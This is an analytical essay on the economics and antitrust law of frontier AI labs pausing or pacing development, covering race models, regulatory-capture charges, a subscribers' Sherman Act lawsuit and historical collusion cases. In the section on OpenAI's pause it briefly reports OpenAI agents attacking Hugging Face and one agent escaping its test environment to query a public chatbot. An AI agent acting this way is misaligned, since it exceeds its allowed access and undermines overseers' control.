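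It is uncertain whether the leading labs will earn back what they spend on racing. Over the year to the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,127% and its computing costs by 382%. Racing is worthwhile in the example because revenue outgrows computing costs in this way. But Anthropic's adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15% in the latest quarter.

### Why a leader might not want a better model

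Economists have long disagreed about whether a dominant firm wants innovation. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than an outsider would, because profits from the new product replace profits the monopolist already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect.

The lab in the example earns 24 after the cost of serving customers. Suppose a better model would raise that to 40 but would require 25 in extra research spending. A lab with no challenger would gain only 16, less than the research cost, so it wouldn't build the model. An outsider with no sales to lose might earn 30 from the same model, in which case it would build it.

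Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) because they assumed that a challenger could get the invention if the monopolist did not. If the challenger builds the better model first, the leader's profit might fall from 24 to 4. Being first is then worth 36 to the leader (40 minus 4) and only 30 to the challenger, so the leader will outspend the challenger. This holds whenever a monopolist earns more than two competitors would earn together, here 40 against 34. That is usually the case because competition lowers prices. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the leader may still invest less than the challenger when nobody knows how long the research will take.

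A leading lab can therefore race hard and still sincerely prefer a general freeze. It races because a challenger would otherwise take its customers. If a law stops every challenger, the lab makes 19 a year, compared with 10 from winning the race (40 minus 30 for research). But if the freeze lets followers match the lab's existing model, prices halve and the lab loses 1, so it would rather have raced and won.

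Arrow, Gilbert and Newbery wrote about a single dominant firm. The leading labs overtake one another every few months, so each always faces a challenger. Until something stops them all, each lab's motive to innovate before its rivals do is probably stronger than its motive to protect existing profits by waiting.

### Racing for a prize under a shared risk

In those theories, the worst that can happen to a firm is losing its market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) adds the possibility of an AI catastrophe that destroys all the competitors at once. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs during a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, puts 5% into safety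 research and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner, but safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a faster lab has less of it when it reaches each dangerous level.

Each lab maximises

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

H is the cumulative hazard from all labs combined, so e^(−H) is the probability of no catastrophe. T is the month in which the lab finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is the value of a surviving lab, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning that prize. In the main version, the prize makes up half the industry's value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, instead of one third.

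Suppose a lab considers delaying by one more month. It loses 0.25% of its payoff to discounting and about 2.5% because its chance of the prize falls. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that the same delay by all three labs would remove. The lab will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083 (three times 2.75%, rounded). Under a common rule, all three labs delay together and no lab's chance of the prize changes, so a cut of 0.0025 is enough.

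| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
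| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan assumes the 18 months, taking it and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the value of a head start so that racing labs choose to put 50% of their computing power into research. The 69 months follows from these assumptions and requires the labs to stop nearly all capability research. When Gan doubles the assumed length of the race to 36 months, the common rule gives 84 months.

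In the model, if one lab unilaterally cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57%. By Gan's formulas, the cautious lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though the world is safer, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles.

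All three labs gain from a common rule. Gan's figures imply that it makes their combined expected value about 3.3 times as large as under the race. The gain comes entirely from avoiding catastrophe, so with no such risk the labs would do best at full speed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the rule raises their combined value by only about 19%. At that risk, investors who discounted the future at 1% a month would lose slightly from the same delay, although they could still gain from a shorter one. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates of the risk at 5% to 10%, but his method cannot reproduce the race he starts from if the risk is below about 12%.

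In this model, open source has the same effect as a common rule if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so speed does not help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all of them forward together, so each takes full account of the hazard it adds. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. He also assumes that sharing does not change the size of the prize. In practice, labs that shared everything would have little to compete on except price, which would bring them closer to the example's case of halved prices.

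Labs in Gan's model serve customers, but their payoff leaves out the revenue, which is the most important omission for the question of profit. It also leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit customers get beyond what they pay. The common rule moves almost half of all computing power from research to serving customers, yet the model counts neither the income nor the benefit from this shift. It also ignores what customers lose by waiting years for better AI. Gan therefore shows why labs might want a common rule if they fear a catastrophe, but not whether it would raise their profits or leave the public better off.

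### When two firms would slow down without a government

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it, and each would break a voluntary pledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each firm's capability advances at a speed between 0 and 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can occur only while the more capable firm's capability is above the safety level, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

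The firms earn money throughout. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, with α larger than β. Pacing means the leader advances only as fast as safety does, the follower catches up, and the two then advance together.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant risk of disaster that would make endless racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. There are two cutoffs:

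- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and endless racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they don't want to slow down, however much a disaster would harm everyone else. Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer to pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Above 1, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

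In the middle range, a firm would rather pace if it could be confident that its rival would too. That differs from the prisoner's dilemma Axios describes, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. A firm's confidence depends on seeing what its rival is doing. If firms can keep new models secret for a time before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds, and in the middle range pacing may fail if the secrecy lasts too long. Placing outside evaluators in the labs would shorten the period of secrecy. Faster progress in safety and more patient investors also make pacing easier to sustain.

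So pacing can hold without a government if the firms stand to lose enough from a disaster, can detect cheating quickly and expect restraint in return. But Fudenberg and Koh's result covers only two firms, and a follower outside the arrangement could exploit their restraint. They also assume that development costs nothing, so their firms save no money by slowing down. The labs in Gan's model save none either. Both models leave out the saving of 25 that makes a freeze profitable in the accounting example, and the price war that could wipe out that saving.

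### OpenAI's partial pause

The closest real case of a leading lab slowing down alone began in July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, as was much of the work on Astra, an unreleased model that may have critical hacking abilities. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller runs and work on customer products continued.

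OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost is permanent, because the new monitoring systems need about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. The precautions were incomplete. On September 20 another agent got out of its test environment and sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

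Both pauses began in the third quarter, and OpenAI's commercial position did not visibly suffer. Its revenue grew by almost 50% from the second quarter, after 18% growth the quarter before. Anthropic's grew by about 47%, so OpenAI's revenue rose only slightly as a share of Anthropic's, from about 58% to 59%. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew by $0.8 billion, so any money it saved on training was too little to keep the loss from growing.

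These results are weak evidence about the effects of a long pause by one lab. OpenAI stopped only part of its training, and even a complete halt would have set it back by only two weeks. Customers could also go on buying the models it had already finished. The delayed models would otherwise have gone on sale after the third quarter, so any lost sales would come after that quarter too.

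## Accusations of regulatory capture and collusion

A leading lab gains most from a slowdown when its rivals have to slow down too. It can ask a government to require this or make a deal with its rivals, and critics accuse the labs of both. Regulatory capture occurs when public rules are shaped to serve the firms they should restrain. Collusion is an agreement among competitors to compete less.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the US Supreme Court held that companies may campaign together for legislation even if they want it to hurt a competitor. But if they privately agree to impose the same restrictions themselves, they risk antitrust prosecution and lawsuits. A lab that wants a coordinated slowdown and fears an antitrust case therefore has good reason to ask for a law, but doing so invites accusations of regulatory capture.

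### Tests that leave motives aside

Both charges usually turn into arguments about whether a chief executive is sincere, which outsiders cannot settle. A rule's effects are easier to examine. A proposal amounts to capture in practice if it places a larger burden, relative to size, on weaker rivals than on its sponsor, and if a version that was easier on those rivals would protect the public equally well.

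Suppose a follower releases a match for each of the leader's models four months later, and a new law requires approval before any release. If approval takes three months for everyone, the follower stays four months behind. If the law exempts followers, the gap shrinks to one month. If only the follower's models are open-weight, and officials take six months to review such models because they can't be recalled after release, the gap grows to seven months. Only the last rule helps the leader, and even that rule would pass the test if the longer review caught dangers that a three-month review would miss.

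Collusion depends on whether a lab has given up its freedom to decide for itself in return for the same promise from its rivals. OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 regardless of what its competitors did, so it did not collude. By contrast, in its June essay, the Anthropic Institute expected Anthropic to pause only "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". If the other labs accepted those terms, they and Anthropic would have an agreement, however good their reasons.

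A proposal can serve its sponsor and still be sound. The economist Bruce Yandle made the point in 1983 with the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. The laws' effect on drinking did not depend on who had lobbied for them. Similarly, DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes, but the limits were still good policy. A sponsor's self-interest is a good reason to read the details of a proposal closely, but opponents of regulation have interests too, since investors in start-ups and open-weight developers would gain from having no rules.

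### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since 2025. The dispute flared up again in August 2026, after another investor, Gavin Baker, said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and that these rules eliminate start-ups and open-source models. He compared any AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers faced no such delay.

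Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as regulatory capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. His main defence was that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He conceded that AI naturally concentrates economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power, and that open-source models only partly solve this because they need computing power too. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

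Kahn mostly sides with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though big chains find food-safety rules easier to follow. The comparison is weak because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. Rules that leave thousands of restaurants in business could still reduce the number of AI developers from, say, five to three.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece, makes the charge of regulatory capture in more detail. It likens Amodei's proposals to a scheme by brand-name drug makers to design an approval process too expensive for generic drugs. It argues that only rich companies could pay for independent safety tests, that a ten-person start-up could not staff a compliance department, and that businesses that now use open models would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic.

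### What the labs backed in the states

State legislation offers the best check on Amodei's reply, because the texts are public and the companies took positions on them.

| Bill | Main duties | Outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | A safety plan and a means of shutdown before training; yearly outside audits; no release at unreasonable risk of mass harm | Vetoed, September 2024 | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
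| SB 53, California | A published safety framework; reports of serious incidents; protection for whistleblowers | Signed, September 2025 | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead |
| RAISE, New York | As signed, a published safety framework and reports of incidents within 72 hours | Signed, December 2025 | Criticised the stricter version legislators had passed, then supported the signed one | Supported the signed version |

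Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. None of the three applies to a start-up of ten people, because they cover only developers of very large models, and SB 53 and the final RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. The law therefore required little new work from Anthropic, and any extra burden fell on large competitors that had published less about safety. This may give Anthropic a small advantage over Meta or xAI, but it hardly stops new companies from entering the market.

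Anthropic pushed to weaken the stricter bills. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to limit the state's power to act before a disaster happened and to drop a planned agency. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that New York's RAISE Act could impose multimillion-dollar fines on smaller companies for minor violations. The bill's sponsors answered that it did not apply to small companies. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

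This record weakens Sacks's accusation, since a company that wanted rules only it could meet would have had little reason to soften them. It doesn't clear Anthropic completely, because firms can also capture regulation by making it too weak to restrain them. All three bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's own chief architect says most of its 2026 models took fewer, so many of them may not be covered. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the bills would then reach companies behind the frontier that use less computing power, and would have to rely more on the exemption for smaller companies.

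Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 goes well beyond these laws. It would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The cost of testing is unlikely to shut out a developer that can pay for such a training run. If a run costs $100 million, for example, $5 million of tests would add 5%. The power to block matters more, because an official who can withdraw a closed model after a mistake, but not an open-weight one, has reason to be stricter with the open one, as in the example of the seven-month gap. Whether the proposal would work as capture therefore depends mostly on how officials would treat open-weight models. Amodei asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and he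 promises to leave room for open-weight models, but that promise does not settle how officials would treat them.

Political spending shows how divided the industry is. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigns against state-by-state regulation, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Much more money went to resisting state rules than to promoting them. If spending is a sign of attempted capture, it implicates companies that want lighter rules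 at least as strongly as those that want stricter ones.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw almost any business contract, so courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are among the few kinds that are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a coordinated pause is risky for AI labs because it is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and so looks like a restriction of output.

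The labs would first try to persuade a court to use the rule of reason, and they have some support for that. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limits on how many of its members' football games could be televised, because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience of, and nobody has litigated an AI pause. But the association lost even under the rule of reason, and AI labs can plainly make their products without agreeing when to stop.

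Winning that argument might not help, because the Supreme Court has rejected a defence based on safety. A professional association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the justices called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a court may ask whether a restraint helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is good for the public, since Congress has already decided that it is.

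A lab that defended a pause by saying the race is too dangerous would be making the engineers' argument. It would do better to show that the agreement improves the products customers can buy, for instance because businesses will not trust AI agents that nobody has tested to a common standard. That could justify shared tests, but it is harder to see how it justifies an agreement not to train the next model. Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people who are not party to any transaction, but he thinks company lawyers would still have good reason to advise against a pause.

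The financial risk is large because private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. The lab in the earlier example has revenue of $40 billion a year. If a year's pause made its service worth 10% less to customers, they would lose $4 billion and the lab would owe $12 billion, nearly half of the $25 billion that the freeze saved it. Each member of a conspiracy is also liable for the losses of the other members' customers. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

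### Four ways to coordinate a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for a pause. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. Other developers are notified and also stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of each.

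| Version | What commits a lab to pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other labs | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all the labs use | Uncertain, with a reasonable case for the rule of reason |
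| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for complying with it |

With a mutual auditor, no lab signs anything with a competitor, but each promises to stop when a rival's model fails, so one firm's failed test still cuts another firm's output. Antitrust lawyers call this pattern a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common partner. If every lab signed only because the others were signing, a court could infer an agreement among them. Independent auditors and objective tests would help the labs' defence because they leave the labs less room to decide together when to stop.

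The features that would make a pause effective would also make it easier to challenge in court. Labs would trust a pause more if it had firm commitments, notice of failures, inspections and penalties for cheating, but all of these are evidence that an agreement exists.

Voluntary pausing may be more useful than it first appears, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can sometimes sustain a slower pace by watching each other. Courts have long held that competitors who adapt to each other's behaviour without an agreement do not break section 1 of the Sherman Act. Labs that admitted outside evaluators and published how fast they were developing AI could each slow down, see whether the others followed, and speed up again if they did not. But they would have to be careful what they said. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department,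 took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for publicly offering a truce in a price war during a call with stock analysts. Its rival had never accepted, but the FTC relied on a different law, which covers mere invitations to collude.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which makes a subscription worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*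 (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek triple damages and a court order against the slowdown.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it when they responded favourably the same day. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes that work as steps to address safety issues, which could mean sharing test methods as easily as slowing development.

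The plaintiffs don't dispute that the companies' safety fears are real, and after *Professional Engineers* they don't need to. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman then said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's answer as proof that they intended to go ahead anyway.

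The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is the alleged agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to give facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Three executives praised a plan, and one of them left the details open. None publicly promised to train less or to release a model later, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The plaintiffs must also show a loss, which will be difficult if Anthropic has been speeding up, as outside monitors found in November. Anthropic's decision that month to postpone its next pretraining run gives the plaintiffs more concrete evidence, but only if they can connect it to a promise from a rival. No ruling, dismissal or settlement had been reported by early December.

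According to Fortune, the plaintiffs object to a private arrangement among profit-making firms, not to the companies asking for AI regulation or even an antitrust exemption. A pacing law like the one Amodei outlined in November would satisfy that objection but would not answer Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

### The request for a waiver

Pressure to relax antitrust law began before Amodei's essay. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argued for a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security. By mid-September, some senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Amodei called his waiver narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies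 asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

A waiver for conversations about safety could cover test results, accidents and ways of securing a model, but it would not cover a deal on how fast anyone may advance, which Amodei's plan for democratic countries includes. For that, the labs would need either the broad exemption or a law that set the limits itself.

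The administration replied that the companies were digging a moat, treating the exemption as another way for them to entrench themselves. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask both for stricter safety rules and for permission to agree on limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible, though his suspicion is understandable. A lab that feared the race and doubted that Congress would act soon would make both, but so would a lab that wanted a cartel. The terms of an exemption are therefore a better guide to a lab's motives than the request itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they too want safety talks and suggest how to structure them until Washington provides leadership.

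The companies may not need a waiver for much of their joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. One existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge joint research and the work of technical standards bodies under the rule of reason. It does not protect agreements that restrict what else the partners may research, so it would help labs develop a common safety test but not agree to stop training.

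In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. It offered them two positions, one of which was that no exemption is needed because existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation on safety. The experts also weighed whether regulators should give clearer guidance. Such guidance may come fairly soon, as the Justice Department and the FTC are rewriting their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could set out when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but they would not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, or the judges who hear their cases.

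### When carmakers held back cleaner technology

Competitors have been accused of agreeing to slow down a technology before. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents without royalties, so none of them could gain an advantage by inventing a better device. They had also allegedly agreed not to install devices before certain dates. They told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made exhaust controls legally mandatory on 1966 models, and the carmakers found that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. They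 settled the suit in 1969 without admitting guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay such equipment and required them to license their patents free of charge.

In a similar case in July 2021, the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group about €502 million and BMW about €373 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition in cleaning diesel exhaust. The three companies had held technical meetings for more than five years about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. A car with a larger tank can use more of the fluid and clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, which assured each of them that the others would not clean beyond the legal minimum, although all had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished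 a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without the companies fixing prices or dividing up customers.

An AI pause would resemble both cases in form, because competitors would agree to offer less than they could and customers would wait longer for a better product. The carmakers' experience also suggests that a pause among leading firms is fragile when outsiders can supply the technology those firms withhold, as independent manufacturers did in California and open-weight developers might do in AI.

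But competition between the carmakers would have made the air cleaner, because they were holding back equipment that protected other people. The labs would hold back the product that creates the danger, while continuing the research meant to control it. If supporters of a pause are right about the risk, competition between labs makes outsiders less safe. An American court might well refuse to consider this difference, for the reason the engineers lost. European law leaves more room for the argument, because it can exempt an agreement that brings benefits consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. In 1999 the Commission allowed nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because society would save far more than buyers would pay in higher prices. But the makers still competed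 on everything else, and the Commission could calculate the electricity saved, whereas nobody can calculate the benefit of an AI pause with similar confidence.

The 2021 decision also shows where safety cooperation among labs could go wrong. The Commission told the carmakers that some of their joint work was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and shared quality standards for the fluid. By the same reasoning, labs could probably agree on a common test for dangerous capabilities, but agreeing how much to spend on safety would bring them much closer to the AdBlue cartel. If the labs adopted OpenAI's present level of monitoring as a minimum, each could still compete by doing more, but if they agreed not to exceed it, they would be holding back safety technology as the carmakers did.

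## What regulatory delay did to incumbents in other industries

Governments have often slowed down new equipment, new firms or new research, but they have rarely told an industry's leaders to stop improving their product. Economists have measured some of the effects of these delays. Most of the rules were easier on whoever was established, though the advantage lasted for decades in some industries and for months in others.

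### Rules that bind only what is new

Regulators often apply a stricter standard only to equipment built after a certain date, a practice called grandfathering. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, points out that this has some appeal because building pollution controls into a new plant often costs less than refitting an old one, and because changing the rules for people who have already invested seems unfair.

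The drawback comes from the way firms decide when to replace a machine. In Stavins's model, buying a new one is worthwhile if

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M,

where NR is the machine's net revenue per year before upkeep, C(t) is the cost of upkeep at age t, T is the machine's useful life, r is the interest rate and M is the purchase price. Competition keeps NR just high enough for new machines to break even, and owners scrap a machine when its upkeep reaches NR. A rule that raises M stops firms from buying new machines until NR has risen too. The higher NR then makes it profitable to keep old machines for longer.

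Suppose a machine costs $50 million and its yearly upkeep rises by $1 million with each year of age. Ignoring interest, its yearly earnings before upkeep settle at $10 million, and owners scrap it after 10 years. If a rule adds $22 million to the price of new machines only, yearly earnings before upkeep settle at $12 million and owners keep machines for 12 years. An exempt machine that is already five years old would have earned another $12.5 million after upkeep without the rule, and now earns $24.5 million. Customers pay for this gain through higher prices, and the owner has done nothing to deserve it. Stavins argues that this is one reason established firms often support strict standards for new plants.

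Howard Gruenspecht applied this reasoning to the American exhaust standards for 1981 cars. He estimated how car prices affect sales and scrapping, then combined this with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the cost of a new car. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht found that the standards reduced new-car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years, which kept more old, dirtier cars on the road. As a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the stricter standards. Hydrocarbon emissions rose by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower than expected without the stricter standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% lower.

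These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the estimated responses and the assumed cost of compliance. They also concern used cars rather than established carmakers. The rule made used cars more valuable, but those carmakers sold fewer new ones.

Later research confirms the effect and suggests that, for cars, it reduces the policy's benefits but does not reverse them. *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) estimates that a 10% rise in a used car's value makes owners about 7% less likely to scrap it, and that fuel-economy standards therefore lose 13% to 16% of their expected fuel savings. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues) uses half a century of emissions tests to compare standards across vehicle classes, years and pollutants, and between California and the rest of the country. It finds that pollution per mile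 from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s, and that exhaust standards caused at least half of that fall. But most of the vehicle pollution in any year comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which largely escape the standards.

Power plants last much longer than cars, so exempting existing ones has a longer effect. In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit system that in effect forced new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them substantially. Legislators assumed boilers lasted about 30 years and the old ones would soon be shut down, but over 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

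*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) compares exempt and regulated boilers, using records of 1,238 boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017 and adjusting for differences such as age, size and state sulphur rules. An exemption raised a boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points and kept it running for about 787 more hours a year, or about a month. The effect on survival accumulates. If 1.8% of boilers retire each year, roughly the sample average, about 70% last another 20 years, but if 3.3% retire each year, only about half do. The researchers calculate that without the exemption, the older boilers would have emitted 1.6 million fewer tons of sulphur dioxide in 1998, out of 5.2 million.

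The main weakness is that the exempt boilers are older and smaller than the regulated ones, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference. Before adjustment, the exempt boilers run less and retire more often than the regulated ones, the opposite of the adjusted results. Bialek and colleagues think their estimate of the effect on survival is, if anything, too low, because newer boilers are more efficient and would otherwise have outlasted the old ones.

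Evidence from other industries is mixed. In a study of several industries from 1963 to 1992, cited by Stavins, Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that New Source Review reduced the number of new plants and, in industrial chemicals, kept otherwise unprofitable old ones in business. This is the clearest sign in this research that regulation protected established producers. But according to Bialek and colleagues, Arik Levinson found no significant effect on the age of facilities in commercial printing or paint manufacturing.

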